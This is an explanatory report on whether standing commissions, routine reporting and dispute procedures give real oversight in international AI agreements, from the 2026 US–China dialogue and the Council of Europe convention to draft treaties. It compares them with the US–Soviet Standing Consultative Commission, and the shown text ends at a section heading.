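# Standing commissions, routine reporting and dispute procedures in international AI agreements: do they give real oversight?

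## What these mechanisms are and what counts as oversight

No higher authority can make governments keep international agreements, so negotiators often write mechanisms into the agreements themselves. Three recur in treaties on weapons, shared rivers and pollution: a permanent joint commission, a schedule for sending information, and a procedure for disputes. Governments are now copying them in agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), including the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026. AI agreements may concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, or compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and that analysts often count in operations or chips.

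Oversight means that the parties to an agreement can obtain information about one another, check it, get an explanation and bring about a correction. An agreement can have a commission, a reporting schedule and a dispute clause without providing this. Delegates can meet twice a year and learn nothing, and a party can submit a false report on time.

### Commissions, inspectorates and courts

A standing commission is a permanent body set up under an agreement, where the parties meet regularly to run the agreement and raise concerns. Many are consultative commissions, which consist only of the parties' own delegates, act only when all parties agree, and have no power to issue rulings or punish. The best-known example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under their *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972). It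 could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how standing commissions work between two states. Diplomats and technical staff meet in private so that they can speak frankly. In some cases they may amend the treaty or settle how to read a disputed provision. But because a two-member commission has no majority, it deadlocks if relations are bad or the two sides cannot agree on whether a breach has occurred. The aggrieved side can then only act alone, up to and including leaving the treaty.

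An inspectorate is an organisation with its own staff that checks the parties' conduct. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Dai points out that it carries out both routine and special inspections. With an inspectorate, the other parties no longer rely only on what the suspected government chooses to disclose. In some treaties the head of the organisation can also raise a concern without waiting for a rival government to make the accusation. An inspectorate is expensive, however. Because the rules must apply to everyone, the agency spends most of its effort on states that have no intention of cheating, and it still relies on the states it inspects for money and political backing.

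The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, created no autonomous organisation to collect data, settle disputes and enforce compliance, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) stress in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. Each government gathered its own evidence, at first by satellite and later also by exchanging data and sending inspectors to the other side's sites. Each then judged for itself whether the other was complying, and the two governments discussed those judgments in the commission.

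A court of arbitration differs from both. It is a panel that the parties set up for one dispute, and its award legally binds them. It can decide against a party that disagrees, which a consultative commission cannot do, but it has no standing staff looking for breaches and acts only when a party brings a case. It also needs the parties' consent. Chayes and Chayes (1993) observe in *On Compliance* that compulsory dispute settlement is not generally available between states.

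### Reports and disputes

Under routine reporting, parties must send information at fixed times, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. They usually send a declaration, which is a party's own statement of what it holds or does under the agreement. A party must send a notification when a specified event happens or is planned, such as a military exercise or the introduction of a new weapon. UNIDIR warns that treaties use these words loosely and that no universal definitions exist.

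Declarations often begin with a baseline. In the handbook's example, a state declares 35,000 troops and promises to cut them by 10 per cent a year for five years, so after one year it should declare 31,500. If it does, the two declarations are consistent. This is useful to know, but it isn't independent evidence that either figure is accurate, because the same ministry wrote both.

A dispute procedure normally starts when one party formally raises a compliance question, which is a concern that another party may be in breach. The parties talk first. If talks fail, some agreements let them send a technical disagreement to a neutral expert, an outside specialist who decides it, and a legal disagreement to a court of arbitration. Other agreements provide only for talks. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water has no dispute procedure at all.

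A party that has lost patience may also suspend the agreement, announcing that it will stop performing it without leaving it. Chayes and Chayes note that the law of treaties permits this when the other side has committed a material breach. India has taken such a step over the rivers it shares with Pakistan, and calls it "abeyance".

### National technical means

The value of a declaration depends on the evidence the other side has to check it against. In arms control, that evidence has come largely from "national technical means", meaning the satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring that a state itself operates to check another state's conduct. UNIDIR adds that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a government knows, including through espionage, and that negotiators have mostly avoided defining it.

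A satellite's great advantage is that its owner needs nobody's permission to use it. A treaty can also protect its use. Under Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side agreed to use satellites and other technical means of verification in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other's, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. Blinding a monitoring satellite was therefore a breach, whatever it would have recorded. Some agreements also make satellite monitoring easier. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required each party, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos for a set time so that the other could count the missiles from space.

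Satellites miss what lies underground and small activities inside large buildings, and a state can evade detection by working at night or hiding a forbidden activity among permitted ones. Few governments own first-rate systems, although anyone can now buy commercial images. A state that knows of a breach may also be reluctant to prove it, because showing a rival its best images would reveal how good its cameras are.

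The evidence also has to be interpreted. Data may be ambiguous, and the treaty text may be unclear about what it forbids. Podvig and Woolf conclude that assessments of compliance are almost always a matter of judgement, sometimes political judgement.

### The four steps of oversight

UNIDIR defines verification as gathering and analysing information in order to judge whether parties comply. Oversight covers more than that, because a correct judgement can leave everything as it was. It has four steps:

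1. **Obtaining information.** The other parties receive something specific about the conduct that the agreement governs, through a declaration, a notification, an inspection or their own monitoring.
2. **Checking it.** They compare it with another source, one that the reporting party does not control.
3. **Getting an explanation.** When the sources disagree, the party concerned gives an answer that the others can test.
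4. **Securing a correction.** The party changes its conduct or its declaration, or all of them agree to change the rule.

Each of these is a matter of degree. No system detects every violation, and the customary standard in arms control is a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant one early enough to respond.

A hypothetical case shows how a mechanism can pass one step and fail the next. Two states agree to declare every large data centre on their territory each January, and to discuss any concerns in a consultative commission. One declares 10, which gives the other new information. If the second state has no satellites and no other source, it can't check that figure.

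Suppose instead that the government does have satellites, and that its analysts count 12. The check has found a discrepancy, so the government raises a compliance question in the commission. The other side's delegates may refuse to discuss it, and the commission cannot make them. More probably, they will reply that the two extra buildings are unfinished and that the agreement covers only data centres in operation. This might be true, but the government cannot test it, because a hall full of running chips can look much the same from above as one where the chips have yet to be installed. An inspectorate could send someone to look inside. If the agreement allows for a neutral expert, that expert could decide whether an unfinished building counts.

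Suppose the declaring state admits that both buildings are running. If the agreement only requires declarations, the state can correct the record by adding them to its list, and the other side can ask for nothing more. If the agreement caps each party at 10 data centres, adding them to the list would not correct the breach, and two data centres would have to close. If the state declines to close them, the other government has information, confirmation and a candid explanation, but it has not obtained a correction.

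In the most awkward variant, a thirteenth data centre sits inside an old factory, the satellite analysts take it for a factory, and nobody asks the commission about it. The minutes would then record only a dispute over two buildings, promptly resolved, and a reader would probably judge the agreement a success. When the minutes show few problems, a reader cannot tell from them alone whether everyone complied or nobody could see the violations.

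### Two accounts of why states comply

How much the last step should count depends on why states break agreements. Scholars of international relations give two main explanations.

Chayes and Chayes gave the classic statement of what their critics call the managerial view. They assume that states have a general propensity to keep their agreements, and they say that neither this assumption nor the opposite one, that states comply only when it suits them, can be proved statistically. They offer three reasons to find their assumption plausible. Reassessing whether each commitment is still worthwhile takes substantial resources, so bureaucracies follow the established rule. States negotiate treaties at length and need not sign them, so the text already reflects their interests to some degree. And officials, like other people, feel obliged to obey the law.

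If that is right, most breaches have some cause other than deliberate cheating. Chayes and Chayes propose three. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so honest lawyers can disagree about what it forbids. A government may lack the capacity to do what it promised, especially where the real target is private conduct. For example, a state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide must build a domestic system to regulate power stations and cars. Large changes also take time, so a state's early record can be misleading. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend that the parties clarify the rule, give money and expertise to states that fall behind, make conduct more visible, and discuss problems with each other. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

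Under the managerial view, some non-compliance is also acceptable. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to a motorway speed limit, which the police enforce loosely because they want to keep speeding within bounds, not eliminate it. The parties to a treaty likewise need only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on what is at stake.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, set out the rival enforcement view. They accept that compliance is generally good and that punishment is rare, but they question what this implies because the need for enforcement depends on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain little by cheating on a shallow agreement, so it needs little enforcement. A deep agreement needs more because each party would do even better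 if it cheated while the others complied.

Their reasoning comes from game theory. Suppose that cheating brings a one-off gain *G*, that each later period without cooperation costs the cheat *L*, and that a cost one period away counts for a fraction *δ* of the same cost today. In simplified form, a threat to withdraw cooperation for *T* periods deters cheating when

*G* ≤ *L* (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ).

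As an agreement deepens, the temptation on the left grows faster than the benefits at stake on the right, so the threatened punishment must last longer. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent, and set *δ* at 0.95. A threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain an agreed cut of 5 per cent. Under the strongest threat, to end cooperation for ever, the cheat would lose 19 times *L* at that value of *δ*, but even this cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

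Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective penalties are decentralised, with individual states retaliating or linking one issue to another, so their argument does not require a world court or a police force. They concede that shifts in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They also object that the good compliance record is distorted by a selection effect, because states tend to sign, and set up institutions for, agreements they already mean to keep.

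Both camps want conduct to be visible, but for different reasons. Chayes and Chayes, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, argue that a high chance of discovery deters a would-be violator regardless of the prospect of sanctions, because discovery reduces what the state can gain from the violation. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already argued the opposite: the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. On the managerial account, a commission that obtains good explanations has done most of its job, and corrections will usually follow. On the enforcement account, an explanation from a state that gains from its breach achieves little until somebody can impose consequences that outweigh the gain.

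Either view could explain the two undeclared data centres. Perhaps the agreement never said whether an unfinished building counts, or the ministry that compiled the list has no register of what private companies build. A meeting and some technical help would then fix the problem. Or perhaps the government wanted the extra compute and expected no penalty. The depth of the commitment gives some indication of which to suspect. Declaring data centres requires a government to give up fairly little, unless it values the secrecy itself, while a cap of 10 requires it to forgo computing power that its rival might be secretly building. The two views give different advice on deeper commitments like the cap.

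## What current and proposed AI agreements provide

The United States and China lead the world in AI, but their agreement on it is only a few sentences long. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is longer and legally binding, though it does not cover most of what happens before a developer releases a model. The strictest texts are proposals by researchers, which no government has adopted.

### The US–China dialogue

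American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Each government then published its own summary of the meeting. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, so Geopolitechs judged in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the meeting had mostly been preparation for later ones.

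The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from the agencies for science, planning, the internet and industry. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel on safety and security.

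Both sides said they were interested in continuing. But they had no joint text, so neither government was obliged to call a second meeting, and the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

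Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both discussed the subject on television. Bessent described a protocol of best practices that would keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Trump was less specific, saying when asked about guardrails that they were possible but hard to agree on while the two countries were competing.

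The talks began on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent also wanted protocols for agreeing on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue and part of the eighth round of trade consultations.

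It was the first only if one leaves out Geneva. The ministry was in effect counting from the start of a new channel run by economic officials. The trade teams already meet often, so the AI talks can share their calendar, but this may also expose the AI talks to trade disputes. The two countries' tariff truce, for example, runs only to 10 January 2027.

### Two readouts of one agreement

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China published it as the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House published its version in a fact sheet, which the Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two texts match almost sentence for sentence. In both, the countries establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and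 benefits of AI, promise another exchange, and announce a separate channel for AI incidents.

Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference probably matters little in practice, but within a day of the summit the two governments had given different accounts of what they had agreed.

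The two texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "in November 2026" in the Chinese text and "by November 2026" in the American one. The Korea Times took the American phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month. On that reading, the two presidents could satisfy the commitment by discussing AI themselves, without any meeting of specialists.

Neither text contains much of a legal mechanism. They do not list the members of the dialogue, fix how often it will meet after November, create a reporting duty or set out a procedure for disputes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that even the incident channel came without a definition of an incident.

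The governments were more specific about other subjects at the same summit. They put a Board of Trade into operation to handle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. They also set up a Board of Investment, which the White House called a structured channel for raising investment problems, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two militaries agreed to complete a written memorandum on crisis communication. So the AI provision was probably thin by choice, or because the two sides couldn't agree on more, and not simply because these governments write all their agreements that way.

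The dialogue also falls short of a standing commission because it has almost no agreement to administer. In the terms that Downs and colleagues use, the commitment is about as shallow as one can be, since neither government has promised to build fewer models, test them in a particular way or declare its computing power. A delegate who learned something alarming about the other side's models could raise it, but could not call it a breach.

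### What the dialogue might become

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a more substantial exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

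Such an exchange would give each side information about the other's methods, but it need not include any particular model's results, which a worried government would most want to see. Trump also set a limit after the September summit, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

American specialists disagree about what the US-China talks are for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects two proposed aims. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development to some extent and American development modestly. The article considers this a mistaken copy of arms control. The industry analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but thinks the governments could define red lines for matters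 such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. The article considers this more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

The disagreement matters for oversight. The agreement McGuire wants would create obligations, and the dialogue would need some way to verify them. If Brookings is right about what is achievable, there would be little to verify, and the sensible measure of success would be whether officials understand the risks better and misread each other less. McGuire seems to doubt that his aim can be achieved soon. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he has also said that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, and that talking could still build some confidence.

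The two governments set the next round for 27 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group (聯合新聞網), described several recent rounds of contact between the two teams about the agenda, participants and topics, again within the trade consultations. It is unclear whether the November round went ahead as scheduled or what came of it.

### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

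VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Chinese readout included a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. The White House had not yet released its own readout when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly after the meeting.

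The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from the news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian AI, but weaker because it records what one leader proposed, not what both accepted.

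Bessent described two different rules in one television appearance. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him speaking first of "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and AI-controlled drones then chose their own targets, the second rule would be satisfied, because a human launched the operation. The first would probably be broken many times, because the drones would be choosing targets without a human.

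TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the governments would have to settle which operations are major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a precise rule would be hard to monitor, because a satellite image of a missile launch looks the same whether an officer or a computer gave the order.

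Xi and President Joe Biden set a precedent on a narrower subject at Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new dialogue began. It too was a statement of principle without a procedure for checking compliance, but both governments could later be held to the wording the White House published.

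### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The convention enters into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

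The convention has all three devices that the US–China texts mostly lack. Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, where government representatives consult periodically and can identify problems in applying the treaty, recommend how to interpret it and propose amendments. The Council's secretary general convenes the conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties ask. An unwilling government therefore cannot prevent a meeting by refusing to arrange it, as it could in a two-member commission.

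Article 24 requires each party to report to the conference within two years of joining and "periodically" after that. The convention sets no interval for later reports and leaves their format and process to the conference. Each government reports on its own activities, much as it would in an arms control declaration, but it describes laws and policies instead of counting weapons. Other parties can often check whether a law exists by reading it. Finding out whether officials apply it to a particular AI system is much harder, and the convention provides no international inspectors to check this.

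The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI relies on oversight bodies inside each country. Article 26 requires every party to have independent mechanisms for overseeing compliance, with the powers and resources they need. This could produce better information than a foreign delegate would obtain, because a domestic regulator may have legal access to documents and premises. But the government suspected of a breach also designs and funds the regulator.

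Article 29 requires parties that disagree over the treaty to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the conference. They could choose arbitration, but neither party can force the other into it. The conference can make recommendations and help the parties reach a friendly settlement, but it cannot order a government to do anything. Chayes and Chayes would probably not find this especially worrying, since a conference can still help with unclear rules and weak administration.

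The convention's scope is a more serious limit for anyone interested in frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that spends a year training a powerful model may therefore do most of that work outside the convention. For private companies, each party can also choose between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

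Under Article 25, the parties agree to share useful information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. This is the provision most likely to reveal information about a model before its release. But the parties agree to share it only "as appropriate", so each government decides what to send.

### The United Nations bodies and the safety institutes

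A UN General Assembly resolution created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and publish an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and other participants discuss that report and exchange experience. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

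The panel and the dialogue are permanent enough to count as institutions, but they do not oversee anyone. The Assembly asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, so the panel can describe a danger but may not tell a government what to do about it. It also has no right to demand a company's test results or visit a laboratory. The dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a binding decision. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, so neither covers the subject of the Shenzhen understanding.

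The panel may still help with oversight indirectly, because governments that disagree about whether a capability is dangerous need an independent account of the evidence. Its account would do little to settle a dispute over an actual breach, because published research rarely reveals what a particular laboratory has done recently.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, provides more direct information about individual models. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, launched it in November 2024. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare their results. If their scores differ, the test may be faulty or the model may have a weakness that appears only in one language.

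These exercises are real checks by people who do not work for the developer, but they serve mainly to improve testing methods. The institutes do not verify any state's promises, and members have no duty to submit their countries' models. China was not a founding member, so the network does not help the United States and China, the two countries with the most reason to doubt each other. The voluntary reports that companies submit under the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, have a similar gap.

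### Two proposals with inspectors

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would form a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that frontier models have already passed, and monitor smaller runs above a lower threshold. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

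The draft agreement starts with hardware because large training runs need many specialised chips, and chips are easier to find than software. States would locate their AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into facilities that the coalition monitors. A technical body with its own staff would track the chips and verify their use. An executive council of member governments would oversee this body.

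In the earlier example of the unfinished data centres, the suspicious government could now ask for an inspection, and somebody could count the chips.

Article XI, on disputes, is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under that treaty, a state that suspects another can ask the executive council to obtain a clarification, which the other must give within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a place it chooses. The draft similarly lets a member raise a concern, demand an answer and take the matter to the council if the answer does not satisfy it. A separate article lets members take protective action themselves against dangerous AI development, which is close to the decentralised punishment that Downs and colleagues thought most effective.

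The council can put pressure on a small state fairly easily, but the correction might not work against the two leading members. If inspectors found a forbidden training run in California or Shanghai, the remedy would depend on what the other great power was prepared to do. The draft would also require states to give up an enormous amount, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

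In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a less sweeping arrangement called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could continue to train models above a compute threshold, but only under close supervision. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

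The condition makes the treaty easier to sign than a ban, because a government that believes its companies' models are safe can expect them to pass. But competent testers may disagree about whether a risk is "unacceptable", which makes the condition harder to verify than a count of chips or an estimate of operations. A pause could cost a company billions of dollars, so an institute that answers to the company's own government would be under pressure to find the risk acceptable. Foreign institutes would have less reason to be lenient, though a rival government's institute might have reasons to be too strict.

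### The agreements and the four steps of oversight

The table shows what each text provides on paper. The entries for the two proposals assume that governments adopt them and carry them out.

| Agreement | Obtaining information | Checking it | Getting an explanation | Securing a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue (2026) | Only what officials choose to share | No provision | Officials can ask; no duty to answer | No provision, and no limit to enforce |
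| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (2026) | No known provision | No known provision | No known provision | No known provision |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Report within two years of joining, then periodically | No international inspectors; relies on domestic bodies | Consultation in the Conference of the Parties | Recommendations and voluntary settlement |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Published research, not reports on compliance | Panel weighs the research but cannot demand data | Voluntary discussion | No provision |
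| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Test results that members share | Joint tests of the same model | Technical discussion among members | No provision |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | Declarations and tracking of chips | Monitoring and challenge inspections | Duty to answer, with appeal to the executive council | Council action and protective measures by members |
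| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025 proposal) | Audits above a compute threshold | Oversight by a network of institutes | Auditors question developers | Power to pause development |

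## How a joint commission works and what it has settled

American and Chinese officials can now raise concerns about AI with each other, but they have almost no agreed rules for judging them. The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission did have agreed rules, mainly in two agreements from May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles.

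The commission met in secret, but its first years are fairly well documented. Senators questioned the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, at a closed hearing in September 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the declassified transcript, with some passages deleted, and a State Department report on the compliance questions each side had raised. Almost all of this evidence is American. It comes from an administration that was asking the Senate to approve a second treaty on offensive weapons, SALT II, and so had a reason to present the commission as a success.

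### Duties, members and meetings

Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the two governments would use the commission to:

- consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might be ambiguous;
- provide, voluntarily, information that either side thought necessary for confidence in compliance;
- consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- consider strategic changes that affected the treaty;
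- agree on procedures and dates for dismantling or destroying weapons;
- consider ways to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider further limits on strategic arms.

The word "ambiguous" let a government ask about something odd without first alleging a breach, but the word "voluntarily" left the other government free not to answer.

Each side had a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it wanted. The American president appointed the commissioner and deputy, and a senior intelligence officer went along to advise on protecting sources. The Soviet commissioners were generals. Everard's *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation* describes a Soviet delegation that arrived with its statements already written and could not discuss anything outside its instructions, so the answer to any hard question had to come from Moscow.

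The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The first eight sessions lasted between two and eleven weeks, according to the dates in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). By the time of the Senate hearing, 15 sessions had been held and a sixteenth was under way. The two delegations took turns as host. Everard recounts that the guest normally spoke first, so the Soviets suspected a trick when Graybeal asked them to host twice in a row because the usual American room was unavailable.

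Compliance questions took up only a small part of these sessions. Buchheim testified that the delegates spent most of their time on implementing the agreements, including working out how to dismantle a missile silo.

### From a suspicion to an answer

In 1973 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. The Interim Agreement banned work on new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos violated it if they were for such missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative American think tank, put their number at about 150 and noted that they reportedly had blow-away doors and suspension equipment like a launcher's.

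A finding like this went through three stages in Washington. An intelligence group compared it with the text of the agreements. A National Security Council working group from the departments concerned then reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do. The president decided whether to raise the matter, and the commissioner received instructions.

Buchheim told the senators that there were no formal criteria for this decision, only common sense. A question should not expose intelligence sources, be trivial, or be more trouble to investigate than it was worth. It also had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement. Simply asking what the other side was doing at some site, he said, "would lead to madness". Nearly every question in the US–China dialogue on AI will be about what the other side is doing rather than about the terms of an existing agreement.

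The process was slow. Everard dates the first American query about the silos to June 1973, but Graybeal testified that compliance questions reached the commission only in early 1975, at a special session that the United States requested. The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, the protected posts from which crews would fire missiles. The Americans kept watching, discussed the matter again in 1975 and 1976, and closed it in early 1977, when their own intelligence supported the Soviet account.

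Senator Gordon Humphrey later complained that the question took seven years to resolve, since the first of these silos appeared in 1970, and that the resolution amounted to accepting the Soviet position. Everard answers that the disputed additions dated only from early 1973 and that the Soviet position was correct. Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that Moscow would install 150 illegal missiles when the United States was certain to notice.

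In this case, the commission supplied only the third of the four steps of oversight. American intelligence had obtained the information and did the checking. But the explanation was specific enough to check, and without it the analysts might have kept counting the silos as possible launchers.

### A radar that went quiet

In the second case, the Soviets changed their conduct but admitted nothing. The ABM Treaty banned both sides from testing ordinary air-defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking such missiles in flight. The Soviets might have been turning the SA-5 into an illegal missile defence, or they might have been using the radar to measure their own missile tests, which was legal.

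When the Americans raised the question, the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and added that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The United States had announced the same exemption in April 1972, in a statement interpreting the treaty. The radar activity stopped soon after this exchange.

The State Department pointed out that a working missile defence would have required large and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system, which nobody had observed. The Heritage Foundation, however, reported that the Soviets had carried out more than a dozen tests before the formal American complaint, enough to collect the data they wanted. The Soviets would have switched off the radar whether they were giving way to the complaint or had finished their tests, so the shutdown doesn't show which account is right. Graybeal said there had been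 good reasons for the delay in raising the matter, but if the Heritage Foundation is right, the delay gave the Soviets time to collect their data.

### The rules for dismantling launchers

The commission's most substantial product was a set of procedures for retiring weapons. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union put new missiles on submarines if it retired an equal number of older launchers, but did not define "retired". The commission spent much of its first three sessions working out a definition and similar rules for missile defences. The American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the procedures on 3 July 1974.

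Old launchers had to be dismantled so that reactivating one would take longer than building a new one. The Soviets had four months to do this, starting when the replacement submarine left port for sea trials. Graybeal estimated the Americans got about 80 per cent of what they had first asked for. On the opening day of each session, both sides reported what they had dismantled.

These reports were sometimes more accurate than American intelligence. At one session, American analysts expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the threshold at which replacement became compulsory, but the Soviets reported 23. The analysts rechecked their evidence and concluded that the Soviet figure was right.

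The Soviets were due to finish dismantling 51 launchers by early 1976 but were late with 41 of them. They admitted this in the commission before the Americans could raise it. They promised to catch up by 1 June and agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, though the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson claimed they did not finish until October.

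Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and said it violated the procedures, not the Interim Agreement. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement they were meant to carry out. A CIA official replied that he was not a lawyer. Either way, the commission had written the deadline itself, so the lateness was plain and the Soviets had little room to argue about the deadline's meaning.

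### The missile that stayed

Things went differently with the SS-19, for which there was no such definition. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones but set no line between the two. The United States had wanted a limit on volume. When the Soviets refused, it announced that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one, which was the SS-11, at 69 cubic metres. The Soviets then replaced the SS-11 with the SS-19, which the Heritage Foundation put at about 100 cubic metres.

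American diplomats raised the matter in 1975, but they could only say that the missile was inconsistent with their own statement. The commission soon dropped the subject because the SALT II negotiators were discussing the same definition, and Graybeal feared that the United States would be buying "the same horse twice". The Soviets kept the SS-19, and SALT II eventually accommodated it by making it the upper limit for a light missile.

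### The other questions and how they ended

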